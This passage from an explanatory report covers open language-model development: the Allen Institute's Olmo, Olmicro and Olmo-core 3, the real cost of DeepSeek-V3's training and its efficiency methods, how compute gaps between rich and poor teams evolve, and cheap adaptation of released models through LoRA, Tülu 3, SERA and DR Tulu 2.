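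These donors have more influence over which work gets done than over the institute's findings, and there is no sign that they have interfered with the findings. A grant for climate modelling cannot pay for the next Olmo, and if the Fund for Science and Technology turns towards applications, the NSF and Nvidia award will matter more to the model builders. Nvidia supplies slightly over half of that award. The rest is public money, which makes the project less dependent on one company, but it will still need a new funder after five years.

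The finished models depend less on Nvidia than the training software does. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, report that a Google team retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from scratch on Google's own chips, repeating both pretraining and the middle stage of training. The new model matched the original on tests that used text outside the training data.

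Google did this to test its training software, MaxText. It chose Olmo because the institute had published the data, settings, code, logs and checkpoints, which let the team compare its own run with the original. The run also confirmed that another group could get an equivalent model by following the institute's instructions. By the usual formula, training 7 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That would cost around $430,000 on rented H100s, and few universities could have afforded to run the same check.

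### Is the institute still training models from scratch?

In June 2026 some outsiders said that the institute was giving up large-scale pretraining. A staff member disputed this, and the institute's later statements and releases support the staff member. In May, interim chief executive Peter Clark had already said that open models "remain fundamental to what we do" (Ai2, 2026). On 9 October the institute wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training" (Ai2, 2026). It also adapts models that others have released, as it did for its SERA coding agents, but this has not replaced its own pretraining.

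The next Olmo is a mixture-of-experts model. A team can make one cheaply by "upcycling" a finished ordinary model, which means copying part of each layer several times to serve as the experts and then continuing training. Tao and colleagues instead train from scratch, citing an earlier study that compared the two methods on a small Olmo model. The upcycled model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead after 600 billion. Olmo models train on trillions of tokens, so upcycling's early advantage would not last.

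The institute has not announced the new model's size. Its training software gives some idea of what it could attempt. Tao and colleagues measured 858 trillion useful operations a second per chip when training a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 B300s:

858 × 10^12 × 512 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day

At that rate, the 512 chips could repeat some of the training runs described so far in the following times:

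| Training run | Compute | Time on 512 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B pretraining | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP | 28 days |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model (planned) | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 71 days |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 166 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 36 years |

These figures are optimistic, because different models run at different speeds and breakdowns took up about a fifth of the time when the institute pretrained Olmo 3. Still, the institute could train a model that needs several times as much compute as Olmo 3 if it can reserve the chips for a few months. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, which took 82 per cent of the GPU-hours last time.

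Another non-profit, Marin, has already completed such a run, so fully open pretraining in the United States no longer depends on the Allen Institute alone. Marin finished pretraining its 535-billion-parameter model on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

### What Olmo-core 3 does

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo-core 3, a new version of its training software, in October 2026. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (2026), Kyle Wiggers of the institute calls it one of the core systems behind the next Olmo. The software's main purpose is to make mixture-of-experts models practical to train.

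Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If N is the number of experts and K the number the router picks, the sizes are:

P_total = P_always + N × P_expert

P_active = P_always + K × P_expert

P_always is the number of parameters that every token uses. Suppose a model has 5 billion of these, plus 128 experts with a billion parameters each, and the router picks four experts for each token. The model then has 133 billion parameters but uses only 9 billion on each token. The amount of computation per token depends on the 9 billion, but the chips still have to store and update all 133 billion.

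The institute's older software split the parameters among the chips, then gathered them again for every small batch of text and discarded the copies afterwards. Adding experts therefore slowed training, even though each token needed hardly any more arithmetic. The new software keeps each expert on its own chip and sends the tokens there. The chips combine their corrections once per training step instead of once per small batch.

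Tao and colleagues tested models ranging from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 chips to 1.2 trillion on 512. They also fitted a model with 2.38 trillion parameters in a short test of capacity, but the institute did not go on to train a finished model of that size.

They also found a fault that other developers may have missed. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle, so developers add a penalty for uneven routing to the loss. In one run the penalty fell while the routing became more uneven, so anyone watching only the penalty would have thought the balance was improving. The team named this failure "Token Gerrymandering". The evidence is a worked example and a single run, which show that the fault can occur but not how common it is. The paper also describes six ideas that the team tried and dropped, which could save other groups from testing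 them.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro

The institute has also tried to get more from each training token. Standard language models use attention, which lets them look back at every earlier token in a passage. Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, replaces some of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a compact summary of the passage and update it with each new token. In the institute's tests, it matched Olmo 3 7B's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens.

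For models of the same size, halving the tokens roughly halves the cost of pretraining, but that saving was measured on only one exam. Ai2 reports that the finished hybrid beat Olmo 3 in every main area it tested and did slightly worse on two additional tests, one of them in mathematics. The hybrid was slightly worse than Olmo 3 at finding information in passages of 4,000 tokens but better in passages of 8,000 or more.

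Olmicro applies this design to models small enough for university laboratories. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The institute presents them as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU. Researchers had asked for small, modern models they could study on modest hardware.

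Pretraining the smallest model took about a day on eight B300s, and the largest took about a week on 128. By the usual formula, a group could repeat the smallest run for around $1,200 on rented H100s and the largest for about $143,000. Groups that cannot afford a full run can start from one of the 1,707 checkpoints the institute released and test changes to the data or method.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model averages 56.5 on the institute's tests. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, averages 56.7 but was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The institute also fitted a trend line to the scores of its four smaller models and predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This suggests that a team with few chips can use small training runs to forecast the results of a larger one, at least over this narrow range of sizes.

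Olmicro is less suitable than Pythia for isolating the effect of model size. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same text. The institute pretrained its smallest Olmicro model on 423 billion tokens and its largest on 5.07 trillion, so the largest model may do better on a task because it is bigger or because it was trained on 12 times as much text.

### Science, climate and robotics

Much of the institute's other work in 2026 is the kind its main funder reportedly prefers, including the Asta project, which builds AI tools for scientists. AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model released in October, writes reports with citations from a set of papers, and researchers can run it on their own machines. Another tool, AutoDiscovery, proposes and tests hypotheses from a table of data, and shows the code and statistics so that scientists can check the results. The institute is working with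 Providence Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle to use AutoDiscovery in cancer research.

Besides the climate model that Google is funding, the institute develops OlmoEarth, a family of models that analyse satellite images. Ai2 lists a new version from October 2026 that includes ready-made data for the whole planet, so users do not have to process the images themselves.

The robotics team concentrates on simulation, where robots can practise without damaging anything. MolmoSpaces, which Ai2 (2026) described in March, contains more than 230,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 objects and 42 million examples of how to grasp them. The team also released MolmoAct 2, a model that controls robots, and people downloaded its models and data more than 400,000 times in just over three weeks. Ai2's *Molmo 3*, from December, introduces models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that locate objects in three dimensions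 from images.

A small laboratory can contribute more easily in these areas than at the frontier of language modelling. The models are smaller, and progress depends partly on satellite data, robot simulations and the help of doctors or climate scientists, which a large chip budget cannot replace. But unlike Olmo, these projects would not give researchers a large language model whose training they can inspect, even if they succeeded.

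### Research that needed Olmo's training data

The institute's strongest argument for continuing with Olmo is the research that others do with it. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study by the consultancy Arb Research and several universities. Developers often search their training data for benchmark questions and remove them, but a search for matching words can miss rephrased questions. The researchers used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to study them. They found that rephrased questions in the training data can raise test scores and make models seem to improve more than they have.

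That result casts some doubt on Olmo's scores, even though its makers had tried to remove test questions. Companies' models may have the same problem, but because the institute works openly, its models face criticism that competitors avoid.

In a study led by Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, researchers found that language models can treat logically equivalent facts, such as a statement and its reverse, differently depending on how often the names in them occur in the pretraining text. Establishing this requires counting the names in that text. Yuan He said that Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work.

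*Represented but misread* (November 2026) relied on Olmo's checkpoints. The study compared six models before and after post-training and concluded that post-training changes how a model turns the information it holds internally into answers. It could follow this change through each stage for two Olmo models and Apertus 1.5, but for models from Google and Alibaba it could compare only the versions before and after post-training. Olmo 3 was especially useful because the institute had trained the same base model in three ways: to reason, to hold conversations, and by reinforcement learning alone. Researchers can use these versions to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of the fine-tuning that usually comes before it.

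### Lambert's warning about post-training

Lambert bases his judgement that fully open post-training is "falling further behind" on what other developers release. He points to two methods they are improving quickly. One is on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades text that a weaker model has written, instead of supplying answers for it to copy. The other is training models to carry out long tasks with tools. Lambert also says he never got another large post-training project started at the institute after Olmo 3.

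Marin's experience supports part of his case. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion parameters that uses 2 billion on each token. By the project's own tests, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer says that little good data for reinforcement learning is public and that the free software for it is immature. Some companies get around these problems by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams. Snowball's lag is a single measurement, so it shows that an open project is behind but not that the gap is growing.

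Lambert still sees value in open work. He regards the institute's best work as research infrastructure, because it publishes complete methods that many other people use to answer questions its own staff would never have time for. When he visited a leading university, many graduate students told him they were building on Olmo. He also thinks that medium-sized open models trained for one task can compete with frontier models on price, and that the public needs scientists who understand AI and do not work for the companies selling it.

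The institute similarly argues that if most of a project's computing goes into experiments, publishing only the final model wastes most of what its researchers learned. Google reproduced Olmo 3 7B, which shows that other groups can use what the institute publishes.

How much the delay matters depends on what a researcher wants to study. Olmo 3 was good enough for finding rephrased test questions, and Olmicro will be good enough for many experiments on how models learn from text. But studying how the newest models learned to work with tools for hours at a time requires an open model with comparable training.

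## DeepSeek and whether cheaper training lets small teams catch up

The Allen Institute for AI's shortage of chips would matter less if better methods could make up for it. In early 2025 many people thought DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had shown that this was possible. DeepSeek had released an open-weight model called V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

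### Why people took the figure as proof

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, while its largest rivals had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. Yet V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 59.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its performance was comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models of the time.

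Commentators compared the cost with a much larger figure for OpenAI. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares V3's $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a similar figure, "up to $100 million", as the reported cost of the earlier GPT-4. OpenAI has not published a cost breakdown for either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the DeepSeek and OpenAI figures cover the same expenses.

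DeepSeek encouraged the hope that cheaper training would let small teams catch up. Zhao, Deng and colleagues wrote in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that designing models and hardware use together was "leveling the playing field for smaller teams".

### What the $5.576 million covers

The figure is a number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
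|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The total is about twice the $2.75 million for Olmo 3 Think 32B, which is the same kind of figure.

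DeepSeek said that its stated training cost left out earlier research and experiments. Its report lists eight trial runs that tested two design choices, on models using 2.4 billion or 20.9 billion parameters per token. By the usual formula, those eight runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 11 per cent of V3's pretraining compute, but more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Post-training looks almost free partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of an R1 model, whose own training cost is not in the table. The table also excludes salaries, data collection and the purchase of the chips.

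DeepSeek was never a small project in the sense that EleutherAI was, though it has disclosed little about its staff or how many other chips it has. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the company's early work. DeepSeek lost 935 million yuan (about $139 million) in 2025, according to figures from The Information cited in *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026). That is 25 times the V3 figure. When the company first took outside investment, in 2026, Liang reportedly put in 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) himself, nearly as much as the total assets of the foundation that supports the Allen Institute.

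### Using a small part of the model for each token

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion on each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert processes every token. The 248 experts left over in each of those layers account for the difference between the two totals, so the size of one expert is:

(671 − 37) × 10^9 / (58 × 248) ≈ 44 million parameters

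V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives its pretraining compute:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times Olmo 3 32B's total and half of Apertus 70B's. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that much compute would take 2.3 million H100-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek reported, so the reported cost is believable. Most of the saving comes from the small number of active parameters.

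DeepSeek compared the pretrained model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 82.9 | 82.7 |
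| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 |

V3 did at least as well overall as Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Some of its lead in mathematics and programming probably comes from its training text, in which DeepSeek had increased the share of both subjects. The saving is also large partly because Llama 3.1 405B used so much arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B needed 394 billion operations per token, so V3 saved only 37 per cent against that model, though it also scored higher on most tests.

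The usual penalty for uneven routing can make a mixture-of-experts model worse, so DeepSeek mostly relied on a simpler correction. The software adds a number to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, it lowers that number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it slightly for underused ones.

The experts were also spread across many machines, and sending tokens to them took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and wrote software that sent some tokens while the chips worked on others. This kept the chips' slow connections from cancelling out the saving, but each chip still averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second, no better than in an ordinary well-run training job.

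### Compressing the attention memory

When a model processes a new token, it uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information the model takes from it. The software stores these lists to avoid recalculating them for every new token. Each layer of V3 has 128 "attention heads", which use the earlier tokens in different ways. Each head has a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers for every token, so storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

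DeepSeek reduced this in three steps:

1. The model multiplies its 7,168-number description of a token by a learned matrix, which shrinks it to 512 numbers.
2. The software stores those 512 numbers and another 64 that carry information about the token's position.
3. When a later token looks back, other learned matrices expand the 512 numbers into keys and values for all the heads.

At two bytes per number, the memory for each token is:

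(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the attention keys and values it stores for each token to about 70 kilobytes. Without compression, they would take up about 4,000 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory by having groups of attention heads share keys and values, needs 516 kilobytes per token. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52, so the same chips can serve more people with V3. This makes V3 cheaper to run but explains little of its low pretraining cost.

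DeepSeek has continued in this direction with its V4.1-Flash model, from September 2026, which needs a quarter as much fast memory for stored attention data as the previous generation, according to *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资* (宋, 2026).

### Calculating with fewer bits

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and in theory double the speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. If a large group of numbers shares one scale, a single unusually big number stretches the scale so far that the small ones round to zero. So DeepSeek split the numbers into small groups, some with as few as 128 numbers, and gave each group its own scale.

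The H800 also lost precision when adding up long lists of products. In a test with lists of 4,096, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive calculations, including attention and routing, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

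### What a small team can copy

DeepSeek published V3's weights and described all three methods in detail. Much of this was already public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) says that V3 was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough" and points out that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020.

Attention compression is the easiest of DeepSeek's methods to adopt, because it changes only the model's equations and works at any model size. A small team can also use a mixture of experts, as Marin and the Allen Institute do, but this reduces computation, not memory use. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of V3's size takes nearly 11 terabytes of memory. That would fill the memory of about 134 H100s before they process any text, so a group with 100 of these chips has to build a smaller model.

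The A100s that EleutherAI and BigScience used cannot train with 8-bit numbers. The newer generation that includes the Allen Institute's B300s can, and it directly supports giving each small group of numbers its own scale. DeepSeek's communication software is harder to reproduce. Its engineers wrote their training system from scratch and tuned parts of it for the H800 with low-level instructions, so a team with other hardware would have to redo some of that work. DeepSeek did not release V3's training text, so outsiders cannot copy it.

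### How much research goes into one final run

Estimates by Epoch AI for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai give some idea of how much research DeepSeek's figure leaves out. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, the institute used its own earlier estimate. It worked out the Chinese companies' final runs as follows:

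1. It listed the models each company released, shifting the dates by one quarter because firms pay for training before a release.
2. It took the FLOP for each model from its database, or estimated a range where the company had disclosed too little.
3. It divided the FLOP by the chips' realistic speed to get GPU-hours, and multiplied these by a price of roughly $1.50 to $3.
4. It repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different speeds, prices and FLOP counts to see how much the answer varied.

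| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Allen Institute's 82 per cent share for development fits the same pattern. If DeepSeek's spending followed it, the research compute for V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate rests only on an analogy, but it is a better guess at the cost of developing V3 than $5.576 million.

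A company that learns from others' papers and models should need fewer experiments, so its final runs should take a larger share. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, seems to fit this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, close to those of the other two companies. Three companies are too few to show how much a company saves by learning from others.

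### The falling price of an answer

People also cite the falling cost of running models when they discuss small teams' prospects. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA's hardest questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

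The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it.

Other measurements differ a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models write many more tokens. Zhu follows prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so both results can be right.

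None of these figures measures the cost of training. A developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, as the Swiss team did with Apertus. Prices also depend on what customers will pay. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for V4-Pro by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. 江 reports that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent.

A small non-profit benefits from cheap answers when it uses a model to write training data, grade attempts or help with programming. But it still has to pay for its own pretraining, and that cost has fallen more slowly. In the figures Pilz and colleagues collected, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together these cut the cost of training about 3.6-fold a year, though language models may have improved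 at a different rate.

### Two teams with budgets a hundredfold apart

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year. Both effects apply to everyone who has the new methods, including the richest developers.

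Suppose one team spends $1 billion a year on training and another spends $10 million, and that efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year for both. The table shows what each budget buys, measured in millions of dollars at the first year's efficiency:

| Year | Richer team | Poorer team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 36 | 100 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 130 | 100 |
| 3 | 46,700 | 467 | 100 |
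| 4 | 168,000 | 1,680 | 100 |

The poorer team passes the richer team's starting point of 1,000 after about 3.6 years. By then the richer team can train with the equivalent of 100,000. Faster progress would shorten that time, but the ratio between the two teams would stay the same.

Real models show the access effect. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This lag is much shorter than the wait in the example because the people who run these models did not have to train them. Many of the models come from large companies, and Chinese open-weight models in particular have become a common starting point for other developers.

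The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that frontier companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability, so they compete with open models on price as well as quality.

### What could change the ratio

The example favors the poorer team by keeping both budgets fixed. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the richer team's budget grew that fast and the poorer team's stayed the same, the ratio would reach 6,400 after three years. The poorer team would still reach the old frontier on the same date, but the new frontier would be much further away.

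DeepSeek has the best claim of any company to have replaced scale with efficiency, but it has responded to cheaper training by trying to get more compute. Its first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan, and China's national AI investment fund took part, as 邹 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*. In October it was reportedly raising another 100 billion yuan. The two rounds would total about $22 billion, or 4,000 times the V3 figure. Computing power was the main priority, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The company has advertised jobs for a data-centre site of about a gigawatt and aims to at least double the size of every department, as 智东西's *估值4814亿！曝DeepSeek启动第二轮融资，V4正式版要来了* (2026) reports. That site would have about half the power capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

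Diminishing returns help the poorer team. In DeepMind's formula, the penalties for too few parameters and too little text both fall with an exponent of about 0.3. If a team increases parameters and tokens together, each grows with the square root of compute, so the penalties fall with an exponent of 0.15. A hundredfold difference in compute then gives:

100^0.15 ≈ 2

The poorer team's penalty is always twice the richer team's, but both shrink as efficiency improves. If they start at 0.4 and 0.2, a further hundredfold gain in efficiency brings them to 0.2 and 0.1, halving the gap. Whether users notice depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99 per cent in the early 2000s and more compute could add almost nothing. Liang has reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models run well on gaming cards and can handle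 most of users' everyday tasks. Small teams can catch up on such tasks, but in financial trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a slightly better model may be worth a lot.

Secrecy widens the gap between richer and poorer teams. OpenAI published GPT-2's design and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If better algorithms alone improve efficiency 2.5-fold a year and the poorer team learns of each one a year late, a 100-fold compute advantage becomes an effective 250-fold advantage. Suppose instead that the poorer team could copy all the richer team's findings and use all its own compute for its final training run. If the richer team put a tenth of its compute into final runs, it would have only a ten-fold advantage there. No real project gets that close, but papers like DeepSeek's and the Allen Institute's help other teams narrow the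 gap.

Automated research could widen the gap more than secrecy does, because its effect would compound. Pilz and colleagues suggest that if models become good enough at improving algorithms and chips, the developers with the most compute could run the most automated researchers and keep the results to themselves. If the richer team's efficiency then grew fivefold a year while everyone else's still grew 3.6-fold, a 100-fold gap would grow to about 270-fold in three years and 2,700-fold in ten. Small teams can also rent AI researchers, and discoveries leak when staff change jobs, but small teams have to pay for every experiment the AI researchers propose, and the largest developers have far more chips to run experiments on.

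## Adapting models that others have released

A team that cannot pay for pretraining can download a pretrained model and adapt it. The computing used to train models like DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 cost millions of dollars, but anyone can download the weights for free. Adapting them can cost a few thousand dollars or much less. But the team then depends on the companies that decide which models to release and on what terms.

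### How to change a downloaded model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. It takes little computation because the set of examples is small, but it needs a lot of memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Most of that memory holds the corrections and running totals that training keeps for each parameter.

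Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. A model's layers consist mainly of large tables of parameters, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + s × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The team picks a small r, often around 16, and a fixed number s that scales the correction. The product B × A has the same shape as W, but the team trains only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k.

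Each layer of Meta's Llama 2 7B has four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three of 4,096 by 11,008, or about 202 million parameters. With r = 16, LoRA trains:

4 × 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 3 × 16 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 1,249,280 parameters

The corrections amount to 0.6 per cent of the layer, and about 40 million parameters over all 32 layers. The frozen weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the corrections take up 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold both, with some room left for the text. LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic, because the software still has to run every example through the whole model and trace the errors back.

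The correction is a file of about 80 megabytes, so several projects can share one copy of the original model, but a small correction allows fewer changes to the model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Dan Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned less programming and mathematics with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but kept more of their other abilities.

Either method can use distillation or reinforcement learning. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, compare the two from a small team's point of view. A distilled model seldom gets much better than the stronger model it copies. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, but a weak model fails at most tasks and so learns little from its attempts. It also needs a lot of software to run the attempts safely and coordinate many machines. Recent papers that used reinforcement learning for programming agents had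 about 12 authors on average.

### Tülu 3

With Tülu 3, released in November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI showed that a non-profit could post-train a company's model better than the company had. The institute started from the pretrained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. It fine-tuned them on about 940,000 examples, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

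In the institute's tests, the smaller model averaged 60.4 after fine-tuning, 64.4 after preference training and 64.8 at the end of training. Meta's own assistant, built on the same pretrained model, averaged 62.2. The larger model beat Meta's version by 76.0 to 73.4. Fine-tuning the larger model took 64 H100s for 50 hours, which would cost about $8,000 at $2.50 an hour per H100. That estimate excludes the later stages and the experiments.

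Reinforcement learning added less than half a point to the smaller model's average score. The institute got much more from the technique a year later with Olmo 3. By then it had better software and models that could write out long solutions.

### SERA

SERA is a family of programming agents that the institute released in January 2026. An agent of this kind reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. Training one takes thousands of worked examples, and earlier projects made these by planting bugs in programs and running tests to confirm each repair. Many codebases lack good enough tests. SERA's makers, a researcher, two engineers and two advisers with 32 GPUs, found a way to do without them:

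1. A teacher model receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction, such as a remark that the function has a certain kind of bug. It explores the codebase and makes a change, P₁.
2. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style of a request to a programmer.
3. Starting afresh, the teacher tries to reproduce the change from the description alone, which gives P₂.
4. Software calculates how many of the lines in P₁ also appear in P₂:

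r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

The new model then learns from the record of each attempt, including the searching and reading that came before the edit. In trials with up to 7,400 examples, models that learned from attempts with r = 0 did as well as those that learned from perfect matches, so closer matches did not make better training material. The researchers' explanation is that even a wrong attempt can show how to find the relevant code and turn a request into an edit.

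Shen and colleagues used this method to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. The resulting model, SERA, scored 49.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, up from 24.4 before fine-tuning. Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 50.0. When the models could work with twice as much text, SERA fell further behind, scoring 54.2 to Devstral's 59.1, probably because it had been trained only on the shorter length. The researchers put the cost of beating earlier fully open agents at $2,000, for 40 GPU-days, and the cost of matching Devstral at $9,000.

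A team can also train an agent on its own codebase. Shen and colleagues tested this on three public projects with 8,000 examples each, at a cost of about $1,300 per project:

| Codebase | Specialised 32B model | Its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Sympy | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% |

The first two differences are within the usual variation between runs, so the specialised models matched their teacher on those projects but did not clearly beat it. They are cheaper to run, though, because they have less than a third as many parameters. For Django, 8,000 examples from its own codebase produced a better result than 16,000 from other codebases.

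These prices are low because companies had already paid for the earlier stages of training. By the usual formula, pretraining Qwen 3 32B on 36 trillion tokens took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute would cost $12 million on rented H100s, 6,000 times as much as the cheapest SERA model.

### DR Tulu 2

A research agent answers a question by repeatedly searching and reading, sometimes more than a hundred times. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built its first, *DR Tulu* (2025), by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and then applying reinforcement learning. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, each training run cost about $5,000 in fees to commercial search services, and those services also limited how fast training could go.

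For DR Tulu 2, released on 1 December 2026, the institute built a private copy of the relevant part of the web. Its software starts with a collection of documents and about a hundred seeds, such as names or users' queries. Starting from each seed, an agent explores the documents and writes a question and a way to check the answer. The software then predicts what another agent would search for, downloads the relevant pages once, and serves them locally throughout training.

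*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) compared training agents on a local copy of web pages with training them on the live web. Using the local copy cut the search bill from $4,548 to $17.52, not including the chips, and cut the average wait for searches per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. Agents trained on the local copy did as well on the live web as agents trained there. Agents trained with a less accurate local search engine did better than those trained with a more accurate one, apparently because they learned to keep looking.

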